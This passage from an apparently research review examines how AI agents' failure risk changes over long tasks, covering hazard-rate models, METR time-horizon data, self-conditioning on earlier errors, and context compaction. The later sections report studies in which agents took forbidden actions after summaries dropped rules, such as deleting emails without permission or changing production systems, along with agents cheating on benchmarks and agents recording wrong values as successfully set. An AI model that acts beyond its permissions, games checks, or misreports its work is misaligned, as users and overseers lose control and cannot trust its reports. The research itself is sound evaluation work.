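Here *s* sets the time scale and *κ* the shape. The hazard is constant if *κ* is 1, rises over time if *κ* is above 1, and falls if *κ* is below 1. If *κ* is 0.6, the hazard at 100 minutes is 40% of what it was at 10 minutes. Hamilton's estimates of *κ* were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. He concluded that agents do not accumulate errors and that their risk declines as they get further into a task.

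In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because the shape parameter *κ* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone was not enough, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated *κ* much like that of other models, because a low *κ* would perfectly explain its excellent 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon.

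The choice of curve matters most when the required success rate is high. If an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours, its 99% horizon is about 4 minutes with a constant hazard, but about 16 seconds with a Weibull shape of 0.6. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fitted METR's data about equally well, with each fitting better for seven models. Yet Ord points out that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

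### How one curve can hide three kinds of risk

A falling fitted hazard does not by itself show that risk falls within a task, as Ord had already noted in a footnote. Suppose half the tasks of every length have a half-life of 30 minutes for some agent and the other half have a half-life of 10 hours. The risk per minute within each task is constant. The agent succeeds at 73% of 30-minute tasks, 47% of two-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. An analyst who reads these rates as a single survival curve finds a hazard that starts at 1.2% a minute and drops to 0.13% at four hours, because almost all the agent's successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

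Tasks with different constant hazards can reproduce METR's logistic curve exactly. If the hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/*h*, the average success rate is 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), which is the logistic curve with a slope of 1. Zhao shows that every logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less can arise from a mix of constant hazards. The slope is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons are 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio very close to a quarter.

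Zhao also simulated tasks whose hazards were constant over time but differed between tasks, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The estimated shape was 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for any leading model. The human figure of 0.37 could also reflect differences in hazard, since both the people and the tasks varied.

Rising hazards can produce the same curve too. Zhao's model gives each task its own *frailty* *Z*, a term that demographers use for a person's fixed susceptibility to dying. A higher *Z* means a task that is harder for this agent from start to finish. The risk accumulated over a task of length *t* is *Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*, where *k* is the *within-task shape*. If *k* is 1, a task twice as long carries twice the risk. If *k* is 2, it carries four times the risk, because the later minutes are more dangerous. The agent's success rate on one particular task is then

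*p* = exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*),

and METR's curve is the average of *p* over all tasks of length *t*.

Hamilton's *κ* describes this average, whereas *k* describes a single task, and averaging always flattens the curve. If *k* is large, success on any one kind of task drops steeply at a certain length, but the average still slopes gently when these drops occur at very different lengths for different tasks. Zhao proves that a logistic curve with slope *β* can arise from any *k* of at least *β*, if frailty varies widely enough. Even on a perfectly measured curve, a slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a falling hazard (*k* = 0.8), a constant one (*k* = 1) and a rising one (*k* = 2). Likewise, a Weibull fit of 0.6 shows only that *k* is at least 0.6.

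The curve can rule out falling and constant hazards, if its slope is above 1. It can never rule out a rising one.

### What a second run adds

Economists can separate the two explanations for repeated unemployment by following each person through several spells. Running an agent twice on the same task allows a similar separation, because the frailty is the same in both runs.

If the runs are independent, both succeed with probability *p*², which equals exp(−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*). The total risk has doubled. In the model, a single run would carry this doubled risk if the task were longer by a factor of 2^(1/*k*), since raising that factor to the power *k* gives 2. This holds for every task whatever its frailty, so it also holds for the average. The chance that two runs both succeed, known as pass^2, is therefore

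pass^2(*t*) = *S*(2^(1/*k*) × *t*).

When the horizontal axis counts doublings of task length, the pass^2 curve is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/*k* doublings. With a constant hazard, two runs are as risky as one run of a task twice as long, so the shift is one doubling. With a rising hazard, a smaller increase in length doubles the risk, so the shift is smaller.

If a logistic curve has a slope of 0.8 and tasks are exactly as long as the 50% horizon, one run succeeds with probability 0.5, and two runs both succeed with probability 1/(1 + 2^(0.8/*k*)).

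| Within-task shape *k* | Hazard during a task | Extra length that doubles the risk | Chance that one run succeeds | Chance that both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls | 2.38 times as long | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | constant | 2 times as long | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 2 | rises | 1.41 times as long | 0.50 | 0.43 |

If the agent either always or never solved each task, both runs would succeed half the time. If it had an even chance on every task, both would succeed a quarter of the time. No version of Zhao's model with this logistic curve gives a figure that low, however.

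METR's description of GPT-5 allows a rough estimate of *k*. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds in half its attempts at the mixed tasks, two runs of the same task both succeed between 42% and 44% of the time, depending on how much the mixed tasks differ. With a slope of 0.8, that puts *k* near 2. This estimate of *k* is a little high, because an agent that succeeds six times out of six might fail the seventh.

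The differences in the table are hard to detect with the available data. With 100 tasks of this length, the standard error of the two-run figure would be about four percentage points, and the figure differs by only seven points between constant and rising hazards. METR's 228 tasks range in length from seconds to about 30 hours, so an analyst has to combine evidence from the whole curve.

A weaker form of the test doesn't require the exact Weibull shape. If the average hazard never rises as tasks get longer, the two curves must be at least one doubling apart at every point. A smaller gap is evidence against both falling and constant hazards.

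### METR's runs under this test

Zhao applied the test to two public releases of METR's data, TH1.0 (170 tasks, about 41,600 runs) and TH1.1 (228 tasks, about 24,000 runs). The releases share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than two separate experiments would give. Zhao estimated the shift 1/*k*, which is above 1 when the hazard falls and below 1 when it rises.

Across 626 combinations of model and analysis choice, no 95% interval was entirely above 1. The repeated runs therefore don't support the claim that agents become safer as a task goes on. Many of the intervals include values on both sides of 1, however, so the hazard could still be falling for those models.

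Most of the estimates are well below 1 for the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. Four of these models appear in both releases. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Model | Estimated 1/*k*, TH1.0 | Estimated 1/*k*, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.39 (0.18 to 0.71) | 0.52 (0.29 to 0.85) |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.48) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.76) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.45 (0.21 to 0.80) | 0.36 (0.21 to 0.56) |
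| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.04 to 0.57) | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.85) |

In TH1.0, o4-mini is the only other model this strong, and its interval is also below 1. The TH1.0 logistic slopes for o3 and GPT-5 are also slightly above 1, so the single-run curve already points to a rising hazard.

Zhao cites a separate calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that supports the same conclusion. Merlet Echavarría found the task length at which there is a 50% chance that all four of four runs succeed. On average across models, the ordinary 50% horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make it four times as long, and the observed ratio corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6.

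The TH1.1 result is fragile. With all the tasks included, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 1. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten did. When Zhao kept only the tasks with estimated times, six models had enough data to analyze, and none of them had an interval below 1. Smaller samples give wider intervals, which explains part of the change, but the estimates also moved. The median 1/*k* across all eligible models was 0.78 for timed tasks, 0.98 for tasks with estimated times and 0.66 for both kinds together.

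The combined figure is below both of its parts. This could be because the three medians do not cover exactly the same models, or because the combined figure mixes unlike tasks. Zhao shows that pooling two kinds of task distorts the shift if their success curves differ and their shares change with task length. The shares probably do change, since Cotra notes that METR's long tasks more often have human times that were guessed. If agents also find those tasks harder than timed tasks of the same nominal length, pooling lowers 1/*k* and makes the hazard appear to rise more steeply than it does for either kind.

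The model's fit isn't perfect either. If the model is right, the curve for three successes in three runs should be shifted 1.58 times as much as the curve for two successes in two runs. The two estimates of *k* differed significantly for 5 of 20 models in TH1.1 and 3 of 31 in TH1.0.

### What a rising hazard would mean

Reading *k* as a change in risk during a task requires assuming that a task that takes a person two hours is like the first two hours of one that takes four. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption*. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data cannot show whether the assumption holds.

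METR's rules for choosing tasks make the prefix assumption doubtful. METR wants coherent work that doesn't easily divide into independent parts, and it would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A four-hour task in such a suite may need a harder idea than a two-hour task, and the agent may have or lack that idea from the start. Without the prefix assumption, a *k* above 1 means only that the risk attached to a task grows more than proportionally with the human time it takes.

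The two readings can be far apart for the agent that fails only at impassable obstacles, if longer tasks are more likely to contain one. Every run of a given task then ends the same way, so the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one does. The estimated shift is zero and *k* is infinite, which is the most extreme rising hazard the model allows, even though no step has made a later step worse.

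Strong agreement between runs is therefore evidence against Hamilton's view that agents get safer as they go, but it is not evidence that errors compound. Zhao proposes distinguishing compounding errors from hard tasks by running agents repeatedly on nested versions of the same task, such as its first quarter, its first half and the whole task. Evaluators could combine this with error injection.

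### Correlated runs and uncertain human times

The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent. Runs that METR launches together may share a faulty server, or the model's settings may leave so little randomness that every run is nearly the same. Either would make runs agree more often, which would lower the estimate of 1/*k* and make the hazard appear to rise.

Zhao grouped runs into batches by start time and compared agreement within batches to agreement between them. Across all models, there was no sign of extra agreement within batches. This is only mildly reassuring, because in simulations the check detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. For the strongest TH1.0 models, the data are too sparse to rule out even a very large excess. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. All five of these TH1.0 models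 still had intervals below 1, but only three of the five TH1.1 models with enough such pairs did. Using only these pairs would not remove the effect of a fault that spanned several batches.

The choice of tasks can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Benchmark designers sometimes remove tasks that every model or no model solves. APIFlow-Bench similarly excluded chains that nothing had passed. In one of Zhao's worked examples with a constant hazard, removing both kinds of task raised the estimate of 1/*k* from 1 to 1.69, which would look like a steeply falling hazard. An evaluator running this test should keep both kinds.

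Errors in the human times matter because every shift is measured along the time axis. Purely random error makes the recorded times more spread out than the true ones, which lengthens the shift. In Zhao's examples, 1/*k* is 6% to 11% too large, so this kind of error hides a rising hazard. Correcting for it would lower the median for the strongest TH1.1 models from 0.52 to 0.43. But if the recorded values are more like round estimates, with the true times scattered around them, the shift is already right and correcting it would make it too small. METR's data are not enough to determine which kind of error they contain.

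A systematic error that depends on task length would be worse. If experts underestimate how long the longest tasks take, their estimates compress the long end of the time axis and make the estimate of 1/*k* too small.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much the human times affect the horizons. Including the uncertainty in those times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling rate changes by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend.

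The analysis also adds uncertainty as models approach the limits of the suite. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

### How difficulty varies with human time

All these hazard models treat human time as a measure of how much risk a task contains. Nguyen and Fithian tested how well it measures difficulty, using *item-response theory*, the statistical method exam boards use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and success depends on the gap between them. A task's difficulty has three parts: a smooth function of its human time, an effect shared by closely related tasks, and a remainder specific to that task.

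In data on 26 AI models, task difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Curves that allow for this plateau predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried.

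The plateau is a problem for reading the curve as risk over time. Under the prefix assumption, an agent that got through the first two minutes of a task would face almost no further risk until the thirtieth minute. More plausibly, METR's two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are different kinds of work that happen to be about equally hard for a machine. Zhao's single power of *t* also cannot fit a plateau, although the results for the strongest models changed little when Zhao left out tasks shorter than 8 minutes.

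Nguyen and Fithian also found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the model either always or never solved the task. The figure would be about 60% if success depended only on the model and the time the task takes a human. They treat this agreement between runs as a nuisance and give less weight to tasks with many runs, since a sixth run that repeats the first five adds little information. Zhao uses the same agreement as evidence about *k*.

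According to Jonas Moss's 2026 analysis, which Zhao summarises, the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it is calculated for a typical task of a given human time or for the average over all tasks of that length. The average includes unusually easy and unusually hard tasks, so its success curve is flatter than the curve for a typical task. The two curves agree near 50% success and separate at higher success rates. A developer choosing how long a task to give an agent without supervision therefore needs to decide whether to consider typical tasks or the whole mixture, including tasks that are much harder than they look.

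### Watching failures step by step

An experiment that records the step at which each run fails does not need the prefix assumption. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one sweet now or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waited or took the small reward, which ended the run. They collected 84,540 runs from eight mostly small or older models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. An agent fails by not holding out for a better result, so the experiment measures persistence more than skill.

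Bogdanov and colleagues used *discrete-time survival analysis*. They turned each run into one row of data per step, up to the step where the agent gave in or the run ended. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether the agent gives in at a step, given that it has waited so far:

log-odds of giving in at step *t* = *α*ₜ + effects of the model and the instructions.

The terms *α*ₜ give each step its own baseline risk, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that the hazard follows a Weibull or any other curve. Runs in which the agent waited to the end count as surviving all 20 steps.

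Agents gave in during 17.6% of runs. The hazard was 6.2% at the first decision, and the remaining failures work out to about 0.7% per step after that. This looks like the falling hazard that Hamilton inferred for METR's tasks, but here Bogdanov and colleagues had created some of the differences between runs by telling some agents to act as a child, an adult or an elderly person, and telling some that they craved marshmallows. Playing a child multiplied the odds of giving in at a step by 8.7 compared with playing an adult. When the researchers removed these roles, the early spike shrank and the hazard became flatter. Much of the apparent fall therefore came from impatient characters giving in at the start and leaving the sample.

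A related effect appears in runs where agents could see what others did. The average share of peers an agent had seen give in sometimes fell over time, even though giving in was irreversible. Agents with many impatient peers were more likely to give in and leave, so the agents that remained had seen fewer peers give in.

The pooled figures also hide differences between models. GPT-4o mini had an almost flat hazard and hardly ever gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first two or three steps. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early spike and a second rise in the last six steps. This late rise is the most informative pattern because, if each run had a constant risk, the average hazard could only fall.

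Something must therefore change during the runs of those two models, but the experiment does not show what. The instructions gave the number of minutes elapsed, out of 20, at every step, while the agent's context filled up with its earlier deliberations, so the late failures could be a response to the clock or to the accumulated text. The agents' explanations don't show which. Agents mention fatigue much more often when explaining late failures than early ones, but Bogdanov and colleagues suspect the models are reproducing how people write about waiting.

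The existing data allow a more detailed analysis than the pooled one. The 84,540 runs fall into 512 combinations of model and instructions, with about 165 runs in each. Where agents could not see their peers, all the runs within a combination began with the same model and the same text, so they did not differ before the first step. If the hazard declined over time within such a group, heterogeneity could not be the cause. To separate the effect of elapsed time from that of accumulated text, an experimenter could tell a fresh agent that 14 minutes had passed and compare its choice with that of an agent that had waited through those 14 minutes.

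## Editing the history to find what later steps depend on

Recorded runs rarely show whether early errors cause later ones or are only a sign of a hard task. An experimenter can find out by writing the early part of the run. Some copies of the model receive a history with errors, others receive one without, and all then face the same next step. Because the experimenter chose where to put the errors, they don't depend on how hard the task is, and any difference in the failure rate must come from the history. This experiment is possible because a language model will continue from whatever text an evaluator supplies, whereas Greenwood and Yule could not randomly assign accidents to factory workers.

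Curves from ordinary runs lack this control, even for recent models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write code that simulates 3D scenes, groups scores by the number of stages in a task. On one type of task, Fable 5.1 (in the Claude Code harness) and GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 stages as on short tasks. Earlier mistakes could explain the drop, but so could extra chances to fail or harder scenes. GPT-6 Astra's scores declined much less in another harness, Codex CLI, so the model alone does not determine the curve.

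### A running sum with a rewritten history

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user gives one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total only. A turn counts as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. Otherwise one slip would make nearly every later answer count as wrong, and measured accuracy would fall even if the model made no more mistakes.

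They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect at the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce the same result, but per-turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these were wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. The total decline is then the sum of two differences:

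The drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 100 after a history with errors can be split into two parts. The first is the drop from turn 1 to turn 100 after a clean history. The second is accuracy at turn 100 after a clean history minus accuracy at turn 100 after a history with errors.

The first difference measures the effect of length, and the second measures *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its history contains its own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found both. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after a history with no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

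The first difference may reflect more than length. The total starts at zero, so on the first turn the model only has to look up a number. By turn 100 the total is typically several hundred above or below zero, which makes the addition harder. Length and larger numbers had little effect on three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B), which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history. Their accuracy still fell as the share of injected errors rose.

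Making models larger therefore reduced the effect of length but not self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning grew with size, although larger models also have more accuracy to lose. They suggest self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its context. A model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a series of correct answers with a correct one, and a series full of mistakes with another mistake.

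### Thinking and shorter contexts

The Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 was stable across error rates in the history, even when every previous answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains these models to answer correctly instead of continuing the text. Another is that the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models have to reason anew at each turn.

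Sinha and colleagues also noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. The task allows this because every word the user has supplied is still in the context, so the model could recompute the running sum from scratch. An agent that has to build on a file it wrote earlier can ignore its past work less easily.

Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect in Gemma3. This version of the experiment is hard to do well. If the experimenter changes only the final answers, the history contains sound reasoning followed by wrong results, and the experiment instead tests how the model handles contradictions. If the experimenter also writes flawed reasoning, the result may depend on which flaws they choose.

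Shortening the context did help Gemma3 12B, which kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent turns. Smaller windows worked better. A window reduces both the length of the context and the number of visible errors, so this result does not show which mattered. The remedy also suits tasks like this one, where the next turn requires only the dictionary and the latest total.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that failures resembling it made up 48% of those in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), 20% in GAIA (research questions that require tools) and 33% in WebShop (online shopping). They searched for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of earlier outputs, but they did not run an injection test. An agent stuck on a task it can't do will often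 repeat itself too, so repetition alone doesn't show that earlier mistakes caused later ones.

*TopoBench* (2026) inserted chosen faults into correct partial solutions of spatial puzzles. Inserting an early commitment to a wrong path lowered accuracy on one puzzle type by 20.8 percentage points, with almost all the loss on medium and hard puzzles. Repeated reasoning is common in failed attempts, but inserting it had no statistically significant effect. Neither did inserting correct or random text of the same length. Repetition was therefore more likely a symptom of being stuck than a cause of failure.

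### Length and wrong drafts in reasoning models

Long contexts can hurt performance more than the largest models' results on the running sum suggest. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It fell by a similar amount when that information came immediately before the question. Asking the model to recite the relevant facts before solving the problem reduced the drop.

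Thinking does not remove this effect. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models continuing the same partial reasoning were less likely to start checking their work when the context contained extra text. Inserting the word "wait" to make them think longer narrowed the accuracy gap.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found, in tests of 11 reasoning models, that errors in the context can also mislead such models. Each model was given a problem and one or two wrong draft solutions, and was told to verify the drafts before answering. The drafts came from whichever open-weight models did best on each set of problems. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament, with 16 attempts at each.

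| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

Across the four mathematics sets, the change in GPT-5's accuracy after one wrong draft ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 6, while most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. On an arithmetic puzzle whose solutions can be drawn as trees, the models' answers were closer in structure to the wrong draft when they had seen it than when they had not.

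Qwen3-32B is among the models that lost accuracy, so thinking does not protect it from every kind of error in the context. In the running-sum experiment, the wrong answers belong to earlier turns, whereas here the draft is a worked attempt at the same problem the model has to solve, and the instructions force the model to read it. The condition without a draft was also shorter and had nothing to verify, but correct drafts generally improved performance, so length is unlikely to be the main cause of the loss.

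Drafts by other models may not affect a model the way its own errors would. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this by having GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own previous attempt. Its accuracy gradually declined, whereas taking a majority vote over independent attempts steadily improved accuracy.

### Which part of a step fails

A single accuracy figure can hide differences in how the parts of a step respond to the history. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the parts separately in a 400-step ledger task. Each record contains a code, two numbers and a random token. The model must number the record, copy the code and the token, and add the two numbers. If the code has appeared before, it must flag a duplicate instead. The model's answers, including the wrong ones, go back into its context.

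Serval ran Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off 20 times on each of two machines. The record counter never failed in 16,000 steps. Errors in copying the code and in adding did not clearly increase, although the data do not rule out a doubling. Duplicate recognition got worse. On one machine, its hazard rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second, and the figures on the other machine were almost the same.

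Most of this rise comes from harder questions later in the run, since a code can't repeat after a gap of 300 steps until 300 steps have passed. For repeats 5 or 40 steps apart, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so it got no worse at recognising them. In the second half it also missed 28 of 160 repeats that were 150 or 300 steps apart. False alarms on new codes rose from 1 to 39, perhaps because the model had more stored codes to confuse them with.

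Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines, while the error rate for copying and adding hardly changed. At step 100 the block made the median prompt about 14% longer. Without any block, the prompt grew far longer than that by step 400 and the counter still worked, so total length is not a plausible cause. Inserting useful text, a list of the codes seen so far, reduced duplicate errors but also broke the counter in every run.

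In a further experiment, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each new message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. Reminders at every step also prevented failures when the irrelevant text was present. In runs of 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 with the irrelevant text alone, in none with a reminder at every step, and in 19 with a neutral sentence of the same length in place of the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable.

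Serval marks every line after the altered counter wrong because the count is wrong, whereas the rule Sinha and colleagues use for the running sum would mark each of those lines correct because the count still rises by one. An inherited error and a greater tendency to make new errors are both forms of history dependence, but correcting the stored value fixes only the inherited error.

The studies agree that a model's earlier output affects its later steps, and that larger Qwen3 models do better over long runs. They differ on whether a model can keep a carried value accurate. The running sum becomes less accurate while the undisturbed counter stays accurate, which Serval attributes to the counter only needing to add one, whereas the sum requires looking up a two-digit number and adding it. The studies also differ on how much of the decline they attribute to past errors. When Serval counted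 only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the duplicate hazard still rose from about 0.1% to just over 1% on both machines. Self-conditioning can't explain that rise, but the rise is based on only five late errors per machine. Serval did not test thinking models.

### From injected errors to natural ones

An injection experiment shows that errors in the history can cause more errors, but how much of an ordinary decline in accuracy they explain also depends on how many errors ordinary histories contain. Suppose accuracy at turn 100 is 96% after a clean history and 76% after one in which half the answers are wrong. If the loss is proportional to the share of errors, a natural history with 4% errors would lower accuracy by only 1.6 points. An evaluator should therefore inject errors at the agent's natural error rate.

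The kind of error also matters. A model's natural mistakes are usually plausible and often related, as when one misread number leads to several wrong totals. Random wrong numbers may look more like a sign that accuracy is not wanted. To keep the errors natural, an evaluator can take pairs of runs that differ only in whether the model happened to make a certain mistake, then give both the same next step.

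The running sum also gives no chance to recover from mistakes, which agents can often repair. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on a pattern-matching task. Visible errors may help an agent that can fix them, so an experiment that doesn't allow repair may overstate their harm.

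### Clean records and unrepaired environments

When an agent uses tools, an earlier error may remain outside its text history. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an evaluator corrects only the history. They saved 319 states in which an agent filling in a plan had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each state with differently edited histories.

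With the original history, the models got 50% of the next few entries that needed work right. When the researchers rewrote the record so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value, the figure fell to 44%, because the plan still contained the wrong value. When they instead added a truthful note that named the mistake and gave the right value, the figure was 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length.

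The note and the rewritten record contain the same correct value, so seeing the answer is not enough to help. They differ in honesty, but the note also comes from the user and makes clear that work remains, while the rewritten record makes the entry look finished. Most runs also reached the 24-step limit, but the gap between the two edits was already present after six steps.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the record and the environment independently. They stopped an agent just after it wrote to a database, then either kept the write or undid it. They also either kept the success message or replaced it with a failure message. The table shows how often the two models completed the whole task.

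| Message in the history | Write missing from the database | Write present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the message was true. In six of the eight models, a success message helped clearly more when the write was present. Part of the difference may come from wording, since only the failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed.

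A clean-history control for a real agent should therefore restore the environment along with the text. If both are clean, the comparison measures the total effect of the earlier error. If only the text is clean, the agent has to work from a false record, and the comparison may understate how much the error hurt it. Mismatches between the record and the environment are common even without editing. In 393 of the 1,074 original runs that the agent declared finished, the plan held a wrong value that the agent's record listed as successfully set.

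### When the harness rewrites the history

Harnesses routinely edit the history of agents that work for hours. When the context nears its limit, the harness usually asks a model to summarise the work so far and continues from the summary, which developers call *compaction*. This keeps the context short, which *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes as a way to keep models reasoning reliably. But a summary can leave out an instruction that the agent had been following.

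*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of shortening the history from the effect of omitting the rules. Five models worked on simulated tasks in which a forbidden action, such as changing a production system without approval, became available partway through. In four types of task, the models broke the rules in 0% of runs with the full context, 0% with a summary that kept the rules and 87% with a summary that left them out. The researchers removed the rules on purpose, and chose these four types because violations had been frequent in them. Across all ten types in that part of the study, the rate without the rules was 62%.

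*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) had models write the summaries of the history. The agents were given rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and were later asked to do something a rule forbade. Across seven models, violations rose from 0% with the full history to 30% after it was summarized. Agents that had never seen the rule carried out the forbidden action 47% of the time. A violation here usually means doing an ordinary task as asked, so the rise does not suggest that the summaries made the models more inclined to break rules they could see.

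Chen repeated the test on one model, GLM-5.1, using controlled summaries. Violations were 0% in a long uncompressed context, 60% after a summary without the rule, and 0% when the same summary included the rule. GLM-5.1 had looked safe in the main test because it wrote good summaries. On the tasks with company-specific rules, it broke them in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summaries and 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's. Violations after DeepSeek's summaries also depended on the agent, ranging from 33% with Claude to 93% with DeepSeek itself.

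Restoring a lost rule may not undo all the damage. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had an agent suggest emails to delete under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them after compaction. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with violations. When the user restated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One of the summaries had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, and repeating the instruction does not correct such a change.

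These experiments used short summaries, simulated tasks or mostly smaller models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on tasks long enough to need compaction, such as rebuilding a program from its documentation. Summarising earlier and more often did not measurably change the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But on one benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the most frequent summaries and about 0.60 with less frequent ones. The agents' files stayed on disk, so they could usually recover what the summaries left out.

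The rules against cheating existed only in the context. On average, the first summary was missing about one of the three rules, and the tenth was missing about two. Salle and colleagues attribute this to summarising earlier summaries, since a dropped rule is never restored. Differences between models may also contribute, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped more rules per summary than Claude Opus 4.6. If they also summarised more often, they would have produced more of the later summaries. Cheating began before the first summary, so the lost rules can't explain why it started.

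In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 19% of users' instructions. They lost about 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A test that scores only the finished program would miss most of this loss.

Summaries can also add errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action responsible, and in 29 of them that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Successful actions probably also follow summary entries often, so the count does not show how many failures the summaries caused. To measure that, an evaluator could delete the suspect entry, restore the environment to the same point and see how often the agent still fails.

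## Comparing many turns with one turn in safety tests

In several safety benchmarks, agents do more harm over a conversation than in response to a single request. But a conversation usually also words the task differently, spreads it over several turns, fills more of the model's context and gives the agent more chances to fail. To learn which of these differences matter, an evaluator has to keep the content the same and change one thing at a time.

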